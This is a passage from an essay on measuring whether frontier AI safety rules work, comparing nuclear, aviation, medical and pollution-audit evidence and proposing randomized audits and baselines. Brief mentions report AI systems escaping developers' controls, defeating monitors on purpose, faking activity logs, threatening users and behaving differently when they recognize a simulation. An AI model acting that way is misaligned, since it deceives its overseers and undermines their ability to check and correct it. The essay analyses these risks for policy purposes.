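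Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, then re-examined the results for initiating events. After correcting what they saw as errors in the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only data from before 2008. Hausman (2019) responded in a published comment. The finding that divestiture improved safety is therefore in doubt, at least for this measure. Lei and Tsai's result doesn't support the fear that divestiture would reduce safety either, though an insignificant estimate can't rule out a small deterioration.

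The design used to study plant sales could also test a safety rule that applied to only some plants. Even with a hundred reactors and years of mandatory reports, the result depended on whether researchers included two particular years. A study of twelve AI developers would be even more sensitive to such choices.

### How aviation learns from ordinary flights

Aviation has far more data than nuclear power. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the safety rules, so its investigators can conclude that a rule was at fault. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can also report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs. The FAA generally doesn't punish people for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

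These reports can reveal a danger before it kills anyone, but they are a poor way to count dangers, because a rise may only mean that people trust the reporting system more. Flight-data monitoring largely avoids this problem because airlines analyze recordings from routine flights, including those on which nobody noticed anything wrong. Suppose 300 of 100,000 landings are too fast in the year before a new training rule, and 200 of 100,000 in the year after. That fall is far too large to be due to chance. If some airlines adopt the training earlier than others, researchers can also check whether the rest improved without it. They would still need evidence that fast landings lead to crashes.

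The best-known claim about aviation policy comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of government and industry experts who study accidents and choose safety measures for airlines to adopt. The team reported that the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It measures this risk in full planeloads, so a crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1 and a crash that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25. Dividing the total by the number of flights gives the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. A presentation published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, gives 43.9 planeloads of deaths in about 118 million departures from 1987 to 2000, or 0.37 per million.

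The result depends on the measure used. This table compares those figures with the ones in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023). The accidents include any that killed someone or destroyed the aircraft.

| | 1987–2000 | 2000–2022 | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 77 (5.5 a year) | 65 (2.8 a year) | −49% |
| Full planeloads of deaths | 43.9 (3.1 a year) | 13.9 (0.6 a year) | −81% |

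Accidents became about half as frequent, while deaths measured in planeloads fell by four-fifths. A reader who saw only the second figure would probably think accidents had also fallen by four-fifths.

Neither figure shows how much the team's measures contributed, because flying also became safer in the rest of the world. According to MIT News' *Study*, the risk of death per passenger boarding has halved every decade since the late 1960s. The midpoints of the two periods in the table are 17.5 years apart, so at that pace the risk would have fallen by about 70% anyway. But the worldwide trend isn't a clean comparison, because airlines everywhere fly the same Boeing and Airbus aircraft and adopt many of the same practices. Airbus' *A Statistical analysis of commercial aviation accidents 2026* (2026) credits technology and a positive safety culture for the long-term improvement. Airbus has an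 interest in crediting technology, but better aircraft are surely part of the explanation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A good average safety record can hide a dangerous aircraft model. In October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

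Neither crash appears in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's figures, which cover only US airlines. Both are in the worldwide data, yet 2018 to 2022 was still the safest period on record, with one death per 13.7 million boardings. Suppose a new aircraft makes 1% of all flights and is 20 times as dangerous as the average used to be, while every other aircraft becomes 30% safer. Compared with the old average, the overall risk is

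0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 20 ≈ 0.89

so flying as a whole looks 11% safer.

Investigators found the problem by studying how the FAA had approved the aircraft. US law lets the agency delegate some certification work to manufacturers, so Boeing employees were checking Boeing's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. A report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found repeated and serious failures at both Boeing and the FAA. According to ASIS International's summary, important information never reached the agency, and its managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) adds that Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model.

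The accident rate could not have revealed these weaknesses before the aircraft was approved. A regulator would have had to check whether Boeing's reviewers could raise problems and whether the FAA acted on them. Frontier AI relies even more on companies to check their own work. Developers run most of their own safety tests, and from 2028 they will choose and pay the auditors that Illinois requires.

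### Could AI regulators do the same?

At their best, the nuclear and aviation industries count accident precursors, check whether these predict accidents, have independent investigators examine the serious ones, and compare many plants or flights. AI regulators could copy some of these practices more easily than others.

| What the method needs | Nuclear power and aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
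| Stable technology | Reactors and aircraft designs stay in use for decades | Developers replace models within months |
| Known paths to disaster | Engineers have mapped many of them | Many depend on what people or models do with a new ability |
| Many comparable units | About a hundred US reactors, millions of flights | A handful of developers, though each runs millions of sessions |
| Complete reports | Legal duties, backed by inspectors at nuclear plants | Narrow legal definitions and little outside checking |
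| Independent investigation | Permanent public bodies | Mostly by agreement with the developer |

The first two needs are the hardest to meet. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that nuclear energy is the closest parallel to frontier AI, and answers critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons by focusing on civilian power plants. The parallel may be reasonable for liability law, the paper's subject, but it doesn't supply the failure rates that an event tree requires. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that some industrial risks are closely tied to a particular harm, as when a chemical spill makes people ill, while AI risks may be tied to capabilities. The ability to find software flaws, for example, can lead to many different disasters or help people prevent them.

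Suppose that models under test escape their developers' controls four times a year, and that one escape in four reaches another organization's systems. Investigators could count both. Then they would need the chance that such a break-in causes a catastrophe. If one expert puts it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, the yearly risk is either

4 × 0.25 × 0.001 = 0.001

or 0.0000001, ten thousand times lower. No record of past catastrophes exists to settle the disagreement.

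Even so, both experts would agree that a rule that halves the number of break-ins halves this risk, as long as each break-in stays equally dangerous. A regulator could therefore learn something about a rule's effect without knowing the absolute risk. But the danger of each break-in may well change when models improve quickly. If break-ins fall by half but each becomes three times as likely to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises by 50%.

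AI safeguards may also fail together, as the Salem breakers did. A developer that uses one copy of a model to monitor another can't assume that the two make independent mistakes. A model may even defeat the monitoring on purpose, which a pump or breaker can't do. OpenAI's agents, for example, faked parts of their activity logs.

The small number of units is a less absolute obstacle, because a developer with millions of sessions can measure how often a model ignores an instruction about as precisely as an airline measures fast landings. But a law applies to the whole company, so these sessions can't substitute for the hundred reactors in Hausman's study.

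Governments could require developers to report near misses in a standard format, place permanent inspectors inside developers, and create an investigation board separate from the agency that enforces the rules. The outside assessors now working at Anthropic and OpenAI are a small step in this direction, though the companies set the terms. Sattison advises managers of any program that tracks accident precursors to address fear of repercussions and concerns about proprietary information, since both discourage honest reports. A confidential channel like aviation's would help reduce the fear of repercussions. Sattison also recommends keeping reporting and scoring criteria consistent. If AI regulators have to change the criteria, they could rescore old incidents under the new ones so that the counts remain comparable.

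AI investigators also have an advantage over nuclear investigators, who can't rerun the Three Mile Island accident on dozens of other reactors to see which ones would melt down. The UK's AI Security Institute recreated Mythos 5's attack in simulation and tried it on other companies' models. Investigators could do the same after every serious incident and learn within days whether a flaw is limited to one model or common across the industry. They would have to watch for models that recognize a simulation and behave differently in it.

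## Judging a rule by how it is meant to work

In mechanism-based appraisal, legislators set out each step through which a rule should reduce harm and look for evidence that the step works. They can try this before passing the rule, much as engineers can judge a reactor's emergency pump before any accident because they know how it would prevent one. Outcome-based appraisal instead measures whether harm, or a proxy for it, fell compared with what would have happened without the rule. Process tracing also follows steps, but it examines what particular companies have already done.

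Judging a rule by how it is meant to work is appealing for frontier AI because there are so few firms whose outcomes can be compared. Philosophers of science disagree about how much this kind of appraisal can prove.

### Is a mechanism enough?

Most of the argument has been about medicine. In 2007, Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim normally requires evidence that the cause and effect are correlated after allowing for other explanations, and evidence that some mechanism accounts for the correlation. In *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, Williamson (2019) gives the example of two large studies that found a correlation between the heaviest mobile phone use and certain cancers. The International Agency for Research on Cancer found only weak evidence of a mechanism. It considered chance or bias the most likely explanation and did not conclude that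 phones cause cancer.

By this standard, nobody has established that any frontier AI rule reduces harm, because we lack evidence of a correlation. But Williamson distinguishes establishing a claim from acting on it as a precaution. Acting before a claim is established can be reasonable if the action has few downsides or if doing nothing could cause great harm.

In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick (2011) denies that comparative studies and evidence of a mechanism are both necessary. Good comparative studies can be enough, since doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain. Evidence of a mechanism can also be enough if researchers know the whole chain from treatment to outcome, including how each part responds to the treatment, and allow for parts that work only some of the time or have opposite effects.

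Howick gives the example of a large goiter that blocks the airway. Radiotherapy shrinks goiters, and people breathe more easily through a wider airway, so radiotherapy should help them breathe. A later trial confirmed this, and Howick wonders whether running it was ethical. But earlier clinical studies had already tested the shrinkage and the side effects, which left only a simple mechanical step to infer. Most of the steps by which an AI law is meant to work have not been tested in this way.

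A mechanism that works in one place may also fail in another. *Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright 2012) compares two nutrition projects that taught mothers about feeding children and supplied extra food. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, malnutrition fell significantly, and World Bank evaluators credited nutrition programs with half to three-quarters of the fall. Bangladesh copied the Tamil Nadu project, and after six years caregivers there knew more about nutrition, but malnutrition was as common in the project areas as elsewhere.

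Some families gave the project's food to the child and the child's usual food to someone else. In rural Bangladesh, men did the shopping, and in many households a mother-in-law was in charge of the women's work, so the mothers who took the lessons often couldn't act on them. Cartwright concludes that evidence a policy "works somewhere" helps predict whether it "will work for us" only if the new place has the same supporting conditions and every step still leads to the next there.

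### The links in a transparency law

A law like SB 53 relies on such a chain. A duty to publish should produce a truthful document that readers can judge. Readers then put pressure on the firm, the firm changes its conduct, and harm falls. Restaurant hygiene grades are an older, well-studied example. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade based on their inspection score.

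The first link depends on firms telling the truth, which they have reasons to avoid. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing. They add that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. A legal duty makes it harder for firms to stay silent, but Zhu found that developers' own accounts of their revised frameworks left out many of the changes. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public. This is weak evidence that the duty works, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. Restaurants have less chance to mislead, since a county inspector sets the grade.

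Readers must then be able to judge what they read. Diners can understand an A in a restaurant window, but SaferAI's researchers needed hundreds of separate scores to compare safety frameworks, and many commitments were still too vague to check. This resembles the problem in Bangladesh. Publishing a framework may therefore not give an AI company's customers information they can use. Officials and auditors who can see confidential records are better placed to judge it.

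Pressure is the third step. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that customers in Los Angeles responded to restaurants' hygiene once they could see the grades. A business that has built its software around one AI model can't switch as easily as a diner can choose another restaurant, and it may care more about performance and price. But publication does help critics. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments only because OpenAI had published them.

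Some evidence suggests that pressure changes conduct. Inspection scores in Los Angeles rose after grading began, though lenient inspectors could explain part of the rise. OpenAI's engineering changes after British testing are weaker evidence, because they followed reports from government experts, not complaints from people who had read a framework. A firm under pressure could also make its next framework vaguer instead of changing its conduct.

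Even for restaurants, the last link, a fall in illness, is in doubt. Jin and Leslie estimated that grading cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, which made Los Angeles a standard example of successful disclosure. In 2019, Daniel Ho and two colleagues found that Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before grading began, so admissions there would probably have fallen anyway. Using the same method, they also found the same "effect" in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. Evaluators of frontier AI rules have no equivalent of hospital admissions to check.

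### Why plausible steps can make an unlikely chain

Suppose each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A legislator who found every step convincing should therefore expect the chain to fail about two times in three. The whole chain has a 59% chance of holding if each link has a 90% chance, and a 17% chance if each link has a 70% chance.

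Howick warns that independence is often a bad assumption, and it matters a lot here. If the links hold or fail together, perhaps because one strict regulator strengthens all of them, the chain has an 80% chance of working. If no two links ever fail together, the five 20% chances of failure add up to 100%, and the chain never works. Legislators can avoid the assumption by estimating how likely each link is to hold given that the earlier ones did, then multiplying those probabilities to get the chance that the whole chain works.

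A rule may also work through more than one chain. Suppose a truthful document can influence a firm through its customers or through the attorney general. Both routes need the first link, and each then has four more links of its own, with an 80% chance for every link. The chance that at least one route works is

0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.8⁴)²] ≈ 0.52

Estimates for each link are perhaps most useful for improving a draft rule. If a legislature puts the five links at 90%, 60%, 40%, 70% and 60%, the whole chain has a 9% chance of working. Making the first link certain, perhaps with heavy penalties for false statements, would raise that only to 10%. Doubling the third link, pressure on the firm, to 80% would raise it to 18%.

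### Convincing mechanisms that did harm

These calculations treat a broken chain as having no effect, but it can also make things worse. Patients who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die of a disturbed heart rhythm. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this on 1,498 patients, giving 755 of them one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 a placebo.

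The trial ended early, after an average follow-up of ten months. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to die of a disturbed rhythm (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5 times as likely to die of any cause (1.6 to 4.5). The drugs did suppress the extra beats, so anyone using those beats as a proxy outcome would have judged the drugs a success. Someone who judges an AI law by the number of published commitments risks the same mistake.

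Philosophers often cite this case to show that statistics should outrank mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes an objection by the philosopher Bennett Holman, who argues that drug-company sponsorship massively biased the history of these drugs. If Holman is right, the case is less a warning about mechanisms than about relying on sponsors for the evidence behind them. That is a concern for AI, where developers run most of the safety tests.

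Scared Straight programs are a closer parallel to a legal rule. They take young people who have broken the law, or may do so, to meet prisoners and see what prison is like, in order to frighten them into behaving. *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine American experiments with 946 participants and found that the programs did more harm than doing nothing.

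A closely related review, *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, checked whether flawed studies had produced this result. Without two of the weaker studies, the odds ratio was 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.58), meaning the odds of offending were 68% higher among participants. If 30% of similar young people would offend without the program, about 42% would offend after taking part.

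### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

The effects of an AI rule also depend on how firms outside it respond. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a mathematical model, which has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In its simplest version, one company develops a general-purpose AI model and makes it safe to a level b₀. A second company adapts it for a particular use, such as summarizing doctors' notes, and raises safety to b₁. Revenue equals the final level of safety, b₁. If the companies split it equally, their profits are

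developer: b₁/2 − b₀²

adapter: b₁/2 − (b₁ − b₀)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster as a company does more of it. Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25, because further safety work would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue.

Suppose a regulator requires only the adapter to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49. The developer can then do nothing and still collect half the revenue, because the adapter has to meet the minimum on its own. The last column shows a rule that covers both companies, with a minimum safety level of 0.5 for the developer's model and 1 for the final product.

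| | No rule | Adapter must reach 0.49 | Both companies regulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's contribution | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Adapter's contribution | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Safety of the product | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| Adapter's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 reduces safety by 2%, and a lower one can reduce it more. If the companies split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 cuts it by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to keep contributing and the rule has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this model with costs of this form, some weak minimum for the adapter alone will reduce safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

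Regulating both companies makes the product safer and both of them richer. Without the rule, a promise to reach this outcome wouldn't be credible, because once the developer had contributed 0.50, the adapter would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the promised 0.50.

Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure any existing law. The model also assumes that customers pay more for safer products and that the developer can predict exactly how the adapter will respond. SB 53 puts its duties on developers, so it is not the kind of rule that backfires in the model. The warning applies better to proposals to regulate only the uses of AI. Even for those proposals, the model describes another mechanism that someone would have to check, for example by seeing whether developers cut their own safety work after such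 a rule.

### How much evidence should come first?

California officials have argued about this since September 2024, when the governor vetoed SB 1047. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities. He also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd".

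The governor asked the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and other experts to help develop the missing analysis, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Their work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which considers more evidence than past disasters. It has a section on policymaking "beyond observed harms" and looks for lessons in consumer protection and in the simulations used in energy policy. This approach allows for judging a rule by how it is meant to work, though a simulation's reliability depends on its assumptions.

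Casper and colleagues think that demanding too much evidence before regulating AI can prevent anyone from getting that evidence. They compare recent arguments against AI regulation with the tobacco debate, in which a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI (like a ban on a food ingredient), from process rules, which limit how developers do it (more like nutrition labels). They argue that uncertainty can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce information. They propose fifteen process rules, including registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports.

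This argument is strong for duties that impose little burden and produce evidence, but weaker for rules like California's incident reporting, from which outsiders will learn very little.

One argument for waiting is that an ineffective rule can do harm. Safety staff who fill in useless forms have less time to test models, and small companies have fewer people to spare. An ineffective rule can also create what Newsom called "a false sense of security", which makes a better rule seem less urgent. Another group of seventeen researchers, whom Casper and colleagues criticize, wants governments to meet a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies.

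Rules also tend to outlive the reasons for them. Agencies hire staff to run them, and companies that have already paid to comply may want their competitors to pay too. A documentary made Scared Straight famous in 1978, and decades later the reviewers were still addressing agencies that permitted such programs. A frontier AI rule could last even longer, because evidence that it had failed would be hard to collect. Casper and colleagues respond to a related worry, that process rules will lead to stricter ones, by saying this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. Their answer is reasonable, but it doesn't address useless rules that nobody repeals.

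### Acting without an estimate of the effect

A legislature that doesn't know a rule's effect can still ask whether its expected benefit exceeds its cost. It should adopt the rule if

p × f × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that the rule works, f is the share of the risk it removes if it does, r is the yearly chance of a catastrophe without it, L is the loss from a catastrophe, and C is the rule's yearly cost. Take p = 33% from the five-link chain, and suppose that f is 10%, r is 1%, L is $100 billion and C is $20 million. All of these numbers are invented. The expected benefit is

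0.33 × 0.10 × 0.01 × $100 billion = $33 million a year

so the rule is worth adopting, although it will probably do nothing. Changing one input can reverse the answer:

| Change | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $33 million | +$13 million |
| The chance that the rule works is 10% | $10 million | −$10 million |
| The yearly risk is 0.1% | $3.3 million | −$16.7 million |
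| The yearly risk is 5% | $165 million | +$145 million |
| There is also a 20% chance that the rule raises the risk by a tenth | $13 million | −$7 million |

With the other inputs fixed, the rule breaks even at a yearly risk of about 0.6%, or one catastrophe every 165 years. People who disagree about the rule may therefore be disagreeing about the risk, which better evidence about the rule would not settle. Backfiring also deserves more attention than it usually gets, since a one-in-five chance of it is enough to turn this rule from a good bet into a bad one.

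The calculation changes again if legislators can learn from experience. If the rule works, it is worth $100 million a year minus its $20 million cost, or $80 million. If it fails, it loses $20 million a year. Over twenty years, ignoring interest, the choices compare like this:

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, and repeal after two years if it fails | $501 million |
| Wait two years for a conclusive study, then adopt only if the rule works | $475 million |
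| Adopt now and keep it regardless | $260 million |
| Wait two years, learn nothing, then adopt and keep it | $234 million |

Both sides of the dispute can find support here. If legislatures never repeal failed rules, waiting for a conclusive study is worth far more than acting now. But if they learn nothing by waiting, they lose two years of expected benefit. That risk is serious for frontier AI, because a study needs a rule to be in force somewhere, and even then the same few developers may change their conduct everywhere. The two best choices both require someone to be able to tell within two years whether the rule works.

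## Designing AI rules so that their effects can be measured

Whether anyone can tell within two years if a rule works depends partly on how legislators write it. They can't increase the number of frontier developers, but they can make each of the six conditions for a causal comparison easier to meet:

| Condition | What a rule's designers could do | Feasibility and cost |
|---|---|---|
| One definable treatment | Start separate duties on separate dates | Easy, but delays some duties |
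| Observable outcomes | Recheck a random sample of developers' results | Feasible, but needs expert staff and secure access |
| Enough units | Vary the rule among releases or tests, not developers | Hard if the law covers few models |
| Unaffected comparison units | Vary only what a developer can keep separate | Impossible for duties that change the whole company |
| Separate timing | Collect data before the rule, and let a lottery decide who goes first | Cheap, but only if someone starts early |
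| Adoption unrelated to expected conduct | Let a lottery decide whom the rule covers | Cheap to run, hard to defend politically |

### Why more rows are not more evidence

When there are few developers, evaluators can get more data by studying smaller units, such as model releases, individual commitments or single safety tests. Twelve developers with 20 releases each provide 240 rows of data instead of 12. But if the law applies to whole developers, these rows contain much less information than 240 independent ones, because releases from the same developer share managers, methods and budgets.

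Statisticians describe this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two releases from one developer are no more alike than releases from different developers, and 1 if they are identical. Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud (2005), in *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, give the factor by which it inflates the sample a study needs, which is known as the design effect:

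design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of releases per developer. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 240 rows carry about as much information as 240/10.5 ≈ 23 independent ones.

| Releases per developer | Rows from 12 developers | Design effect | Equivalent independent rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 5 | 60 | 3 | 20 |
| 20 | 240 | 10.5 | 23 |
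| 200 | 2,400 | 100.5 | 24 |

The last column can never exceed 12/0.5 = 24, however many models the developers release.

*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick check for studies that can't add more groups. The number of groups on each side must be greater than n × ρ, where n is the number of independent observations the study would need on each side and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes 385 independent observations per side, so with six developers per side, ρ would have to be below 6/385, or about 0.016. The correlation between releases from one company is almost certainly higher than that.

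Zhu's study of safety frameworks analyzes individual commitments, grouped by revision. Developers failed to disclose 70% of material changes when they described a revision in prose, and 61% when they listed changes item by item. Treating all 392 changes as independent gives a p-value of 0.10 for this difference. Zhu preferred a test that kept changes from the same revision together, across eight revisions, which gave 0.13. The correction made little difference here, but it could easily have made a significant result insignificant.

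Smaller units help much more if the rule varies within each developer. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, a 2017 paper, argues that correcting for clustering usually matters because whole groups receive a treatment together. Suppose instead that five developers each release four models a year, and a regulator randomly chooses two of each developer's four to audit. A budget cut at one developer would affect its audited and unaudited releases alike. There are 6 ways to choose two releases from four, so the lottery has 6⁵ = 7,776 possible outcomes, enough that the lower limit on the p-value is no longer a problem.

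The weakness of this design is that developers can apply what they learn from an audited model to unaudited ones. If an audit leads to 10 fixes and the same team applies 7 of them to its next, unaudited model, the comparison will show an effect of only 3 fixes. Brundage and colleagues also warn against judging one component in isolation, because risk depends on a company's security and decision-making as well as its models. A lottery among releases can't measure how being subject to audits affects the company as a whole.

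### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that a regulator can run such a lottery comes from India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state. Factories chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. Properly measuring a typical textile plant's pollution cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

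Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. A lottery put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
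- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the researchers rechecked some of those plants too, and found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the legal limit. For one air pollutant, auditors reported 73% of readings just under the limit, while the rechecks found 19% there. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

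Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the study. This result is less certain than the one about honesty. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and often stayed above the limit.

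Even 473 plants were too few to test the four changes separately. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but this compares results over time, not between randomly chosen groups. There was also tentative evidence of interference, since auditors whose work had recently been rechecked became more accurate at plants under the old system.

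### What an AI regulator could randomize

Random rechecks are the easiest part of this design to copy. Suppose a developer reports the results of 300 safety tests, and government testers repeat 30 of them chosen at random. If 6 results are materially worse than reported, the best estimate is that 20% of the developer's results are too favorable, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 39%. The estimate doesn't require a second developer, because random selection makes the 30 tests representative of the 300. The testers would need the same version of the model, and the developer must not know in advance which tests they will repeat.

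Illinois could also assign auditors at random without denying any developer an audit. Its law lets developers choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's did, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement for outside audits of algorithms. If a lottery assigned auditors to four of eight developers, there would be 70 possible ways to select the four. But with only four developers in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about two standard deviations.

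A better design would give each developer two auditors for the same year, one that it chose and one drawn by lot and paid from a common fund. If the first found 3 broken commitments and the second found 9, the difference could not be due to the developer. It could still be due to the auditors' skill, so the state would need to compare several pairs. Adding a second auditor would double the cost of auditing and use up scarce auditors. The lottery should exclude auditors who use the developer's own model to search its records, since they may miss whatever the model misses.

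Auditing a random half of releases would show whether audits make the models themselves safer. If an audit raised the share of models whose safeguards survive a week of expert attack from 40% to 70%, a study would need about 40 audited and 40 unaudited releases to detect the difference. GovAI counted 375 releases by four companies in eight years, or about 47 a year. At that rate, 80 releases would take less than two years. But most of these models are too small for the state laws to cover, so a study limited to covered models would take much longer.

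The threat of an audit may also improve every release that could be chosen for one. Comparing audited with unaudited releases would miss this effect. To measure it, a regulator could announce a 20% chance of an audit for some releases and an 80% chance for others, then compare how well developers had prepared the two groups before the regulator drew which releases to audit.

### Why thresholds don't help much

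Frontier AI laws already treat developers differently, because their strictest duties apply only above a threshold. Economists often study such thresholds with a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose the threshold is $500 million in revenue, and companies just under it run 20 tests on average while companies just over it run 26. If nothing else changes at $500 million, the law leads companies of that size to run 6 more tests on average.

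Research on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US financial law, shows how much data it takes to measure a rule's effects around a threshold. One of the law's most expensive duties, an outside audit of financial controls, has generally applied only to companies with at least $75 million of shares held by outsiders. The CLS Blue Sky Blog describes a study that used this threshold to estimate the audits' costs and benefits. Dharmapala collected about 161,000 yearly observations to test whether companies were clustering just below it. In frontier AI, there may be no developer within 10% of the $500 million threshold in a given year.

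The method also fails if companies can choose their side of the line by precisely controlling the number that decides who is covered, as *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (2018) explains. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that some companies exempt under Sarbanes-Oxley had an incentive to stay small. Researchers usually check for this by comparing how many companies fall just below and just above the line, as *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) recommends. Sixty below and twenty above would be suspicious, but frontier AI has so few developers that the count might be one below and none above, which would show nothing.

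Developers can control their use of computing power even more easily than their revenue. They plan training runs in advance and could stop at 99% of the threshold, and outsiders usually can't see how much computing power they used.

A regulator could replace a sharp compute threshold with a lottery. The chance of an audit could, for example, rise gradually on a logarithmic scale from zero at 10^25 operations to 100% at 10^26. A developer that cut its training run from 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25 would lower its chance of an audit only from 100% to 95%, so it would have little reason to make the cut. Researchers could then compare audited and unaudited models of similar size. Developers would have to report their computing power confidentially, which would be useful even without a lottery.

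### Records to start keeping now

A baseline takes few resources to collect, but it can't be collected once a rule has changed what developers do. It also makes small studies more precise. If developers' scores before and after the rule have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier scores removes 0.8² = 64% of the variation among developers in the later scores.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic voluntarily reports how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. A baseline would require every developer to report the same measures, preferably before legislators announce a bill.

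Itemized change logs would also take little work, since software can mark every difference between two documents. One Anthropic revision that Zhu traced came with such a marked-up copy, which showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries omitted two. The copy did not show which edits were material, so developers would still need to supply the list Zhu proposes, including whether each change strengthens or weakens a commitment.

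Agreeing on a common definition of an incident will take longer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. Governments could agree on a reporting form before they agree on a definition. The EU code already requires reports to include a timeline, the harm caused, the model's role and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). If every jurisdiction recorded these facts, including for incidents below its own threshold, researchers could later apply one definition to all the incidents.

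Evaluators should publish their plans before they see any results. A researcher who tries ten outcomes with four possible starting dates has 40 chances to find an effect. If the tests are independent and the rule has no effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. But developers can use a published plan to see which numbers to improve. Regulators can limit this problem as Gujarat did, by announcing how often they will recheck results but not which ones.

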